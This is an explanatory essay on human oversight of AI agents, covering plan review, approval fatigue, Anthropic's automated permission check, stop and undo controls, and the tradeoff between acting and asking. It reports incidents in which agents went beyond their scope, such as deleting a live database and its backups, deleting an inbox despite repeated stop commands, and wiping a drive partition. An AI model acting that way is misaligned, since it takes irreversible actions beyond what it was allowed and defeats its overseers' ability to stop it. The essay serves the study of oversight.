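The agent's browser and any code it writes run inside a container, a closed-off part of the computer. The container limits the agent's access to the user's files and keeps it out of accounts she is logged into in her own browser. She can also list the websites the agent may visit, and it must ask before visiting any others.

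If a request seems unclear, the agent asks a question before it plans. It then writes a list of steps in plain English, which the user can edit directly or change by typing a comment. It starts work only when the user accepts the plan, and if the plan later fails, it writes a new one and asks for approval again. Reviewing a plan gives people a chance to add what they know. For example, the agent might propose looking for a laptop charger on Amazon when the user knows that only the manufacturer's site officially sells it.

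Whether an agent needs permission for a single action depends on whether the action can be undone. Magentic-UI's developers labelled every kind of action in advance. The agent can scroll down a page without asking, but must always ask before uploading a file. Clicking a button could open a menu or pay a bill, so a language model decides for each click whether the agent has to ask.

### The same controls on the invoices

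A limit on scope would have required the least effort from the officer. If the agent could write drafts but not send them, none of the six emails would have gone out, however it interpreted "write to suppliers", and she wouldn't have needed to read anything or be at her desk. But she has to set the limit before she knows what will go wrong, and the limit can't separate good actions from bad ones of the same kind. The agent needs to be able to mark invoices as matched, so no simple limit would have kept it from marking the 31 short payments.

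A plan might have had two steps: match each invoice to a payment, then email suppliers about the rest. She would probably have corrected the second step, because she wanted drafts. The plan might not have included the £20 tolerance. In three sets of test tasks, half of Magentic-UI's plans had no more than two steps, and plans that short omit a lot of detail. The agent also couldn't have named the steel supplier in the plan, since it didn't know which invoices would fail to match until it had tried them.

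If the agent had asked her for permission to email the steel supplier, the request would have named the supplier, and she would have refused. But that request would have been one of 17, or one of 400 if she also had to approve every match.

Mozannar and colleagues report that, of the 12 people who did the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks, seven edited the plan before the agent started, usually to add a personal preference. Ten tried to change it while the agent was working, with mixed success, and three were disappointed that the agent had not adopted their changes. An edit that the agent doesn't adopt could do more harm than having no way to edit the plan, because people tend to stop worrying about something once they have corrected it. Six people thought the agent didn't need approval to add an item to a shopping cart, but several wanted to approve payments, and one mentioned emails. Four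 wanted a third option besides yes and no when the agent asked for permission.

### Does reviewing the plan help?

A well-informed reviewer can help an agent a great deal. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on a set of research questions, with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user had a human-written method for solving each question, the agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. Some of that gain did not come from planning, because the simulated user also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. Supervisors also seldom have a written solution to work from.

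*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the agent's original plans were correct and three had flaws.

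Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as well placed if someone trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. It was well placed about half the time in all four groups, so involving people in planning made no difference. Most participants trusted most plans, whether correct or flawed. Depending on the task and the group, 75% to 97% trusted a correct plan, while 3% to 27% distrusted a flawed one.

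Editing often made good plans worse. The three correct plans started with a quality score of 5 out of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. Editing did help with one currency task, where the plan put two trades into a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always left out a trade. Nobody who was unable to edit the plan got the right result, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. People who worked on the plans also found the tasks more mentally demanding and more frustrating.

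The measure of trust has a weakness, because a plan's quality was a poor guide to how well the agent did the task. A plan for paying off a credit card scored 3 out of 5, so trusting it counted as a mistake, yet the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time on its own. The plan for a trip to Japan was correct and most people trusted it, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. It succeeded 6% of the time on its own and 23% of the time when people could check each action. He and colleagues also compared people's trust in the finished work with the actual results, and involvement made no difference to how well those matched either.

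*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better editing tools help people using AMBIPOM, a system for planning the work of several specialised agents. AMBIPOM draws the plan as a diagram, with a box for each step and lines showing which steps use the results of others. Thirteen people from one industrial research lab had to repair plans, most of which could contain errors, and use them to answer questions such as how far apart two basketball players were born. In one session they could edit the boxes by hand or ask for a new version of the whole plan. In the other they could also have the system rewrite a selected part, or merge and split steps automatically.

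People found the richer tools less effort to use, but reached the right answer in 33 of 52 tasks with them and 37 of 52 without. The study is too small to show that the tools made the results worse, but there is no sign that they improved them. The finished plans scored about 2.8 or 2.9 out of 3 for including the essential steps, yet about a third of the answers were wrong.

Even a small correction can break a plan, because later steps may depend on the part that changes. In a separate test, a language model repaired plans for maths problems in response to written feedback. The repaired plans gave the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but 54.5% of the time when it rewrote only a selected part without seeing the rest. Showing it the rest raised the second figure to 65.7%. A supervisor therefore has some reason to review the whole plan after changing one step.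 Participants saw a risk in rewriting everything too, and one compared it to "rolling a dice".

Ten of the 13 participants inspected the plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to find what to fix. Participants checked less as the session went on, and some began accepting results that merely looked plausible. Tiredness is a likely reason, since sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes.

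Agents' planning has improved quickly. The agent in the experiment with 248 people used GPT-3.5 Turbo. AMBIPOM reports that 67 of 200 plans written by that model were faulty or unreadable, compared with 5 for the newer GPT-5-mini. As plans get better, people will find fewer errors in them and have more chances to make a good plan worse. The best reason to review a plan will then be to add information the agent can't know, such as the fact that the officer wants drafts.

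### Taking the plan for the work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use programming agents at work and described four forms of oversight work: setting limits and standing instructions in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched the agent work. Many put their effort into planning and broke jobs into small pieces so they'd have less to review and repair later. Their use of limits varied a lot. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another had hardly touched the default settings.

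When reviewing finished work, several developers in the study treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. One read the plan and looked at the result, but said of everything else, "I don't care what it does in between." This saves a lot of time because a plan is much shorter than the resulting code, but it is only reliable if the agent follows the plan. Other developers in the study had seen agents go off on a tangent, or make an important technical decision and contradict it hours later.

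Interviews can't show how often this habit lets errors through. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most of the tasks were small, which leaves an agent less room to depart from its plan. But in the Japan trip example, anyone who approved the plan and assumed the agent had carried it out would usually have ended up with the wrong itinerary.

### Approval fatigue

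If a plan can't guarantee what the agent will do, the agent can ask before each important action. Claude Code long did this by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after repeated requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

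Anthropic also ran a test of whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing harmful.)

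The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, which blocked 937, or 89%. The check is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's systems. The testers refused only six commands that the check allowed. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published these results to explain why it was making the check the default.

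Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain this drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. After 50 harmless requests, even an alert tester also has some reason to expect another harmless one.

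Fatigue within the session explains only part of the problem. The testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even before they had seen many requests. Perhaps they had already learned to click through such requests in their ordinary work, didn't understand the commands, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs.

Evidence from real work points the same way but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A language model graded the harm. Users were also not randomly assigned to a method, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

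Frequent permission requests can also lead users to loosen the limits on an agent's scope. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for instance, allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off altogether. Running the agent in an isolated container is safer, but Anthropic notes that users must then configure each new capability, and that work needing network access breaks the isolation. The officer might start by letting her agent only write drafts, then tire of sending them herself and give it permission to send everything.

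### What a high approval rate proves

The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users doesn't by itself show that they are careless. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If one request in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Someone who refused three in every hundred at random would approve 97%, but would catch only 3% of the bad requests.

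Its automated check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the work of Anthropic's employees. By approval rate alone, it would look less careful than the users, yet it caught far more of the planted commands. A reviewer needs to refuse the right requests, and the test with planted commands shows much better than the 97% approval rate whether it does.

The same caution applies to plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval and only 3% of its requests for permission, which Anthropic reads as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. But a plan contains many decisions, and a person may reject it because of any one of them. If a plan had 16 decisions and people objected to each one independently 3% of the time, they would reject about 39% of plans without examining each decision any more closely than a permission request. People may also reject a plan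 to ask for a different version, even when nothing in the first was wrong.

There is good evidence that people push back on plans more often than on commands, but hardly any that they push back on the flawed ones. To test whether people judge plans better, researchers would have to plant equally serious errors in plans and commands and compare how many people caught. Anthropic planted errors only in commands. The nearest evidence about plans comes from the experiment with 248 people, in which between 11% and 27% distrusted the currency plan that was bound to fail. That is not much better than the 13.6% of testers who refused a dangerous command, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and different participants.

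### Fewer, larger decisions

A few large decisions still have advantages over many small ones. A person can think about each of three decisions in an afternoon, but not each of four hundred. Plans also use terms that the supervisor understands. The officer can judge "email the suppliers" using what she knows about her firm, whereas a request to run a particular command may mean nothing to her.

The drawback is that a large decision authorises many actions, some of which the person hasn't imagined. In one example from Anthropic, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program). The agent found branches on the shared server and began deleting them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The automated check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic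 examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as permission for the action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

If the officer approves a plan with the step "write to suppliers", it is still unclear whether she has agreed to a complaint to the steel supplier in the middle of a negotiation. Asking her about every email would settle this but would interrupt her 17 times. Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how likely she is to say no and how serious a mistake would be.

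The timing of a decision matters as well as its size. The agent could match the invoices, write all 17 emails as drafts, and then ask once. She would still make one decision, as with a plan, but with the names and amounts in front of her. Two participants who tried Magentic-UI likewise preferred to answer several questions in one interruption. The agent could also wait to ask until she had finished her report, since the delay would not harm the suppliers.

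She could still approve all 17 without reading them, so the list should put the largest sums first and let her remove one supplier without rejecting the rest. The list would probably save the negotiation, because it would include the steel supplier, but it would leave out the packaging supplier, since the agent had already counted those four invoices as matched.

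## Stopping an agent, taking over and undoing its work

Permission requests protect only against actions that someone thought to require permission for. The finance officer's agent was allowed to send email from the start. When she looks up from her report after forty minutes, it has sent six emails and will send the one to the steel supplier in about four minutes. She now needs controls that work while the agent is acting or afterwards.

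### Five controls

The controls differ in how much she has to understand before she can use them.

| Control | What it does | What she needs to know | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the work so that the agent can resume it | That something may be wrong | A point at which no operation is half finished |
| Stop | Ends the agent's run | That the rest of the work isn't worth having in its present form | A way to halt everything the agent has started, including queued actions |
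| Redirect | Changes the goal or method while the work continues | What the agent is doing and what it should do instead | A way to discard steps that the agent planned under the old instructions |
| Take over | Moves the work to her | What is finished, half finished and not yet begun | Work that a person can continue, and an agent that leaves it alone |
| Undo | Reverses an earlier action | Which action was wrong, and what now depends on it | A copy of whatever the action changed, or an action that offsets it |

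Pausing an agent requires the least knowledge of its work, so it usually makes sense to pause first and work out what is wrong afterwards. Taking over requires much more. If the officer decides to write to the remaining suppliers herself, she has to know whom the agent has already contacted and what it told them.

Redirecting an agent is risky if it already has its next step ready, because it may still take that step after its goal changes. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a prototype that numbers each version of the instructions. When someone pauses the agent and changes its goal, the number goes up, and the system discards any action the agent proposes under the old number. TaskVM can't call back an action it has already sent.

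### Where an intervention fails

An intervention has five steps. The officer has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, choose a control, use it, and confirm that it worked. She might notice the count of sent emails, realise that the agent took "write" to mean "send", decide to pause it, press the button, and then check the sent-mail folder to make sure that no seventh email has gone out. (If she pauses before she has a diagnosis, she goes through some of the steps again to decide what to do next.)

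*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents, involving anything from chatbots to programming agents, into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident can involve several kinds. Most of the five steps have a clear counterpart in this taxonomy.

In 152 incidents, people failed to notice an error before it affected later steps or other people. In one, an agent from Lovable, a service that builds web applications, wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications were released with the flaw.

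None of the 12 kinds covers a person who notices a problem but misdiagnoses it. Wang and colleagues based their categories on observable evidence and avoided guessing what people were thinking, so this omission probably reflects the limits of incident reports more than how supervisors behave. In the experiment with silent defects, five participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't recognise it.

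People may be unable to choose the right control because it doesn't exist. In 81 incidents, people could not easily pause, redirect or limit the system. Wang and colleagues found that interfaces offered very little between letting an agent run and switching it off. Someone who wants to keep the good part of an agent's work therefore has a reason to hesitate before switching it off.

In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it. Systems that worked with little human involvement accounted for 54 of these. In one case, an agent in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, so no display would have given anyone time to think.

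In 42 incidents, somebody tried to stop the system or hand the work to a person, but the attempt did not restore control. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, start deleting her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept deleting emails until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200. At an Australian telecommunications firm, a program kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

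An agent has to interpret a stop command typed into a chat like any other message, whereas a stop button can end the program directly. Wang and colleagues observe that people who regained control usually did so from outside the conversation, for instance from a second device. Pressing even a good button shows only that someone has asked the agent to stop. If the agent has already handed eleven emails to the mail server, they may still go out after it stops, so the officer should check the folder rather than rely on a "paused" label.

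These counts show that each of these failures has happened outside the laboratory, but we can't use them to estimate how often interventions fail, because successful stops seldom make the news.

### Taking back the wheel

Researchers have measured takeovers in detail for cars that drive themselves until they need the driver. Takeover time usually runs from the car's request to the driver's first steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. On average, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and when the request came with a sound or vibration. They were slower when using a handheld device or doing another visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

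By these standards, the officer is poorly placed to stop the agent. She is doing a visual task, has never practised stopping this agent, and hears no alert when it starts sending emails. A firm could cheaply provide both the practice and the alert.

Individual drivers can take much longer than the average to take over, and collisions lie at the extreme of the distribution, as two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020), point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. In the pooled studies, takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. A system that gives the average driver just enough time will therefore give many others too little, especially when the takeover is difficult.

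The meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well they drove afterwards. Drivers can put their hands on the wheel from habit, without knowing what is happening on the road. To change lanes safely, they have to see the other cars, judge their speeds and predict where they will be, which takes several glances spread over time. So a driver can take control of the car well before she understands the situation ahead. The pilots of Air France 447 took manual control within seconds of the autopilot's failure but never recognised that the plane had stalled.

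If drivers take over faster when danger is close, some drivers in calmer conditions could have acted sooner but didn't feel they had to. Zhang and colleagues want future research to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. A driver who responds quickly may also have looked at less before acting.

When the officer presses "pause", she is like a driver putting her hands on the wheel. An employer would learn very little about whether supervisors could finish the work by timing how quickly they pressed "pause". The officer has a big advantage over a driver, though, because her invoices will stay where they are while she reads.

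### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Time to read helps only if the user looks in the right place. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people overseeing an agent on web pages with manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share personal data or an extra item slipped into a shopping cart. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, doing eight others. They could pause the recording, let it run to approve the agent's actions, or skip the task to object.

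In 10 of the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation more often as overseers than on their own. They did so equally often in four tasks and less often in two. (The paper counts 14 tasks in which oversight helped, apparently including the ties.) The share who dealt correctly with the ticked box rose from 33% to 80% with oversight, but on a page that made registration look compulsory, the share who avoided registering fell from 40% to 25%.

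The overseers look better in this comparison because a good agent helped them. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator alone, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five test the overseers best, because the agent left the decision to them. Across those tasks, overseers avoided the manipulation in 25% to 82% of cases, and they still did better than people working alone in four of the five.

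Caution protected people from some manipulations they had never identified, because they often abandoned a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Stopping has the advantage that it works even when people don't know what is wrong, but it leaves the task undone.

People overseeing the agent narrowed their attention to the path it had chosen. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of those they did themselves, a small difference for 22 people. Their comments are better evidence of this narrowing. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight people described switching between the agent's text and its screen, often missing actions as the display changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

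Because the agent was a recording, nobody could take over the task and finish it. The study therefore supports using oversight to refuse bad actions, but doesn't show that someone who has watched an agent can do the work better than someone who hasn't.

### Editing while the agent works

People can also correct the work directly while the agent keeps working. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten designers an agent that worked beside them in Figma, a design program. The agent could not tell its own changes from theirs, so it sometimes misread or reversed what they had done. Designers who experienced this avoided intervening again. The researchers then built a second agent, Cleo, which tracks who changed what and updates its plan when a person's edit conflicts with that plan or suggests a new direction.

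Twelve designers made 255 requests to Cleo over two tasks. They worked on the design at the same time as the agent during 34% of the requests, gave it further instructions or a new task during 27%, and stopped it during 7%. In interviews, they reviewed recordings of their sessions and explained what they had been doing. What they expected from the agent depended on why they had made an edit:

- **Adopt the edit.** Some changed one element to show the agent what they wanted, especially for details such as spacing that were hard to describe. They expected it to follow their example.
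- **Carry on.** Some copied part of an unfinished design to develop it separately. The agent was supposed to continue with the original and leave the copy alone.
- **Leave that part to the person.** Some finished a piece of work the agent hadn't reached yet, and expected it to drop that piece from its plan.

Designers stopped the agent when they didn't know how to correct it or thought it would fail whatever they did. Those who didn't yet know what the agent could do often kept watching after they saw a problem, to find out how well it would cope. Waiting is sensible when an agent is laying out a page, but not when an unfamiliar agent is sending emails.

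Suppose the officer changes one of the packaging supplier's invoices from "matched" to "underpaid". She could be correcting that invoice, showing the agent how to treat all four from the supplier, or rejecting its rule about shortfalls. If the agent applied her change to all 31 short payments, it would wrongly reopen the 27 that really were bank charges. Before it follows her example, it should show her which invoices it would change.

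Son and colleagues did not test whether editing alongside the agent produced better designs. Their participants could also see a misread edit on the canvas, but a change to 31 rows of accounts is much easier to miss.

### What undo can restore

How fully someone can undo an agent's action depends on the action's effects. Yang and colleagues call an action reversible if someone can undo it completely, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form. An action is compensatable if its effects last but a further action can offset them, as when someone sends a cancellation after a mistaken notice. Deleting an archive or settling a payment is irreversible.

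Marking an invoice as matched in a spreadsheet is reversible, because the officer can change the entry back and restore the accounts. An email to a supplier is compensatable at best, since she can write again to say it was a mistake, but the supplier has still read it. An apology would repair almost all the harm from a routine query about £40, but less of the harm from revealing to the steel supplier, in the middle of a negotiation, that the firm is disputing a bill. So the same kind of action can be easy to repair in one case and very hard in another, for reasons the agent can't see.

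The two common ways to undo an agent's work are restoring a checkpoint and selective undo. A checkpoint is a saved state of the whole task, so restoring it also discards any good work done since. Selective undo reverses chosen actions and keeps the later ones. The officer would prefer selective undo, because she wants to reopen four matches and keep the other 379. But she has to know which later work depends on those four. If the agent has already used them to calculate how much the firm owes, that figure has to change too.

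Someone has to prepare for undo before the agent acts. Wang and colleagues found 42 incidents in which people had no effective way to repair the harm. Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear temporary files from one project, deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Another agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed a stranger from the waiting list and couldn't put them back.

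Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that an agent's commands often leave clearer records than its clicks on a screen, but that one mistaken command can do much more damage.

Designers can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible for a while by delaying it. If the firm's mail system held each message for ten minutes before sending it, the officer could spend four minutes on the phone with the purchasing manager and still cancel the complaint. The delay would affect every email, but it hardly matters when the recipients are suppliers with an unpaid bill.

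### Editing the state of a task

TaskVM lets a user supervise an agent through a list of facts about the applications it is working in. For each fact, the list shows the value she wants, any value the agent must preserve, and what is on the screen now. If she edits a wanted value, the agent makes the change using the applications' ordinary buttons and menus. In a separate check, an AI model then examines new screenshots and accepts the task as complete only if the wanted values are there and the protected ones haven't changed. Before undoing anything, the system lists which steps it can reverse and which it can't.

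The officer could have protected the number of sent emails and set it at zero. The check would then have flagged the first email, but only after it was sent. It would have missed the price rise for the same reason as Sidekick's screenshot check. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that screenshots prove only what an application displays.

TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 automated tasks, compared with 18 for a simpler agent that acted directly from the screen and 17 for another that wrote a plan first. All three used the same language model. The differences in score are small, and TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent. It was clearly better at restoring an earlier state, succeeding in four of six tests. The other two agents had no command for this and failed all of their tests (three and five). Undo is still hard to make reliable. In a separate set of 18 harder tests,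 TaskVM's only failure was a rollback.

Thirty-seven people then used both TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface to supervise replayed agent runs. On seven-point scales, they rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM, and two used it with chat.

However, their interventions were no more successful. With each interface, 12 of 35 scored attempts were correct at the point where the person had to step in, and 18 of 35 were correct by the end of the task. Nobody succeeded with both interfaces, although we would expect about nine people to have done so by the end if success with one were independent of success with the other. Something in the study's design, perhaps which task each person got with which interface, probably determined who succeeded. The identical rates are therefore poor evidence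 that the interfaces work equally well, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that they do.

TaskVM made people feel more in control, but there is no evidence yet that they had more control. The undo button is still worth including, since people used it without prompting. But a display that raises trust without helping people intervene correctly could make them less careful with the next agent.

### More time to find the same error

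Undo gives people more time to understand what an agent has done. The officer has to understand the email to the steel supplier before it goes out, because she can't undo it afterward. But she can let the agent finish matching the packaging supplier's invoices, read its work the next morning and reopen the four matches then. She no longer has to think as fast as the agent acts, which is the problem temporal mismatch creates.

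There is still a time limit on undoing an agent's work, because other people start to rely on the result. Once an employee submits a quarterly report, changing four of the agent's entries no longer corrects the figures her managers have read. In practice, she has until someone first uses the work in a way that can't be undone.

She also has to notice the error. In the invoice example, the four matches can be reversed all afternoon, but nobody reverses them, because they look like the other 379, and they would in a replay of the agent's actions too. Undo could make matters slightly worse if knowing she can fix things later leads her to check less.

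## Agent initiative and human authority

If the finance officer's agent had asked before sending the first email, she would have had no emails to regret. Whether an agent should ask depends partly on initiative and authority. Initiative means making the next move in shared work, by acting, proposing or asking. Authority means having the final decision when the person and the agent disagree.

### Initiative without authority, and the reverse

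An agent can take a lot of initiative without having any authority. Suppose the officer's agent had matched the invoices overnight before she asked, drafted seventeen emails and proposed a rule for small shortfalls, but couldn't send or change anything until she agreed. She would still have made every decision, even though the agent had started nearly all the work. The agent in the example instead waited for her order, then decided for itself what counted as a discrepancy and sent the emails without her checking them. She could have overruled it at any time, but its decision was final for the six emails already sent.

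Some machines have both initiative and authority. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of a fighter aircraft when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The National Academies credit it with saving several lives but add that it may make pilots complacent. The case for giving the machine authority is unusually strong here because there is no time to ask the pilot, and almost no pilot would refuse.

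The share of decisions a person makes is a poor measure of their authority. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to list the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. But a programmer who lets the agent choose the files can still overrule its choice. The officer made the biggest planning decision herself when she asked for the emails, but the agent's interpretation of her request prevailed.

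### People as tools

In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose giving the agent even more initiative. Their agent runs the whole job and calls on a person much as it would call on a search engine. The person first fills in a questionnaire about her skills, her knowledge, and which decisions need her approval. The agent then breaks the job into parts and calls on her when a part needs her skills, knowledge or approval. The researchers say that "tool" describes how the work is coordinated and does not reduce anyone's authority.

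Tang and colleagues start from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that in tasks where AI alone outperformed people, the two working together often did worse than the AI alone. Tang and colleagues suspect this happens because people have to manage the work. They had 32 people plan trips or outline stories, once with an agent in charge and once directing an ordinary chat assistant themselves. Trip plans averaged 87% accuracy with the agent in charge and 73% with the chat assistant. Independent raters also preferred the agent-led story outlines more often, and the writers reported less mental effort when the agent led.

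The agent was also instructed to guide people, encourage them and challenge their ideas, and participants credited the step-by-step guidance for their results. Better questions may therefore explain the gain, regardless of who was in charge. The paper reports only statistically significant results, so the system may look more consistent than it was.

Under this arrangement the person decides every question she receives, but the agent chooses which questions to send her. Even if the officer had written in her questionnaire that she must approve anything that might damage relations with a supplier, the agent would still have emailed the steel supplier, because it had no information that a negotiation was under way. Some participants reported feeling "carried along".

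### Shneiderman and Maes

In 1997, long before language models, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab argued at two conferences about how much initiative software should take. A magazine published the exchange as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*.

Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which people see the objects they are working on and change them through quick, reversible steps. They learn exactly what each step does, so they can predict the result and take responsibility for it. Software that guesses what its user wants, and changes its guesses as it learns, is harder to predict. He also thought that much of the demand for agents came from poor displays. For example, if the officer had a chart of all 400 invoices, with the percentage shortfall on one axis and the supplier on the other, she could see the packaging supplier's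 four payments in a row at 2% without an agent's help.

Maes replied that people have more and more to keep track of, but their attention hasn't grown. With direct manipulation, nothing happens until users act, so they have to notice every change themselves. An agent can watch for changes on their behalf and act on what it has learned about their habits. There are also jobs people don't want to do, however good the interface is. Maes said she wouldn't repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface. With only the chart of invoices, the officer would still have to match 352 payments and write seventeen emails, as well as finish a report.

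Maes did not see agents as a replacement for direct manipulation, and she agreed that users should be able to understand and control them. She and Shneiderman therefore disagreed much more about initiative than about authority. Agents can now do far more than in 1997, which makes delegation more attractive. But Shneiderman's worry about prediction has also become more serious, because users may now have to predict several hundred steps by an agent.

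### Horvitz's principles

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research tried to combine the two approaches in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In mixed-initiative design, either the person or the agent may act next, and rules set out when each should. His example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open and estimated how likely she was to want a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted one, or opened her calendar with the appointment filled in.

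Horvitz gave twelve principles. Automation should add value over direct manipulation. It should allow for uncertainty about the user's goals, consider her attention when choosing when to act, weigh the benefits of acting against the drawbacks, and ask a question when the answer would settle something important. She should be able to start and stop it easily and refine what it produces, and a bad guess should cause her little trouble. When the program is unsure, it should do less. For example, if LookOut couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it could open the calendar at the right week and leave the rest to her. Finally, the program should behave politely, remember recent exchanges, and keep learning from what the user does.

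The agent would have helped the officer most by doing less. A draft gives her most of the benefit of a sent email and does almost no harm if she didn't want it.

### When to act and when to ask

Horvitz also showed how to calculate whether a program should act, ask or do nothing. In a simplified version, let *p* be the probability that the person wants a particular action. Taking a wanted action gains *G*, taking an unwanted one loses *L*, and doing nothing counts as zero. On average, acting is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is above zero when

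*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*)

If a wanted email to a supplier gains 10 and an unwanted one loses 90, the agent should send the email only if *p*, the probability that it is wanted, is above 0.9. These stakes are invented, and only their ratio matters.

The agent could also ask first, with a penalty *c* of 2 for interrupting her report. If she always answers correctly, only wanted emails go out, and asking is worth *pG* − *c*. Asking is better than doing nothing if *p* is above *c*/*G*, or 0.2. It is better than sending without asking if the expected loss from an unwanted email, (1 − *p*)*L*, is more than *c*, so *p* must be below 1 − *c*/*L*, or about 0.98. Asking is therefore best for most values of *p*.

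Real supervisors miss things, so suppose she approves every wanted email but catches only a share *k* of the unwanted ones. Asking is now worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*)*L* − *c*, and the range in which asking is best shrinks quickly as *k* falls.

| Share of unwanted emails she catches | Asking is best when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 and 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.58 and 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.83 and 0.96 |
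| 30% | 0.89 and 0.93 |
| 22% or less | Never |

The lower limit rises fastest. When *p* is low, most of the emails the agent proposes are unwanted. Even a supervisor who catches 90% of the unwanted ones lets through enough to outweigh the good ones, so the agent would do better not to propose any emails at that level of *p*.

The last row comes from looking at *p* = *L*/(*L* + *G*), where acting and doing nothing are equally good and a question is most useful. Here that is 0.9. One email in ten is unwanted and would lose 90, so a perfect reviewer would save 9 per email on average, and this reviewer saves 9*k*. Asking is worthwhile only if 9*k* is more than 2. In general, asking is best for some value of *p* only if

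*k* > *c*(1/*G* + 1/*L*)

which is about 22% with these stakes. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands refused 13.6%. If the officer did no better, the agent should never ask her about an email. It should send the ones it is more than 90% sure of and leave the rest alone.

Greater possible harm doesn't necessarily make asking worthwhile. If an unwanted email lost 900 instead of 90, she would still have to catch just over 20%, because the agent could avoid the larger loss by doing nothing. Reducing the burden of each question helps much more. If the agent showed her all seventeen emails in one list, with a total burden of 6, the burden per email would be about 0.35 and she would need to catch only 4%. However, she might read a long list less carefully, which would offset some of the benefit.

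### What the calculation assumes

The calculation works only if the agent estimates *p* accurately. The officer's agent presumably treated "write to suppliers" as clearly meaning "send", so it would have put *p* above 0.98 and sent every email without asking. The calculation can't prevent a mistake that the agent rates as very unlikely. Overconfidence also does more harm than underconfidence. If the agent is nearly certain but *p* is really 0.8, each email it sends has an average value of −10, while an unnecessary question reduces the value by 2.

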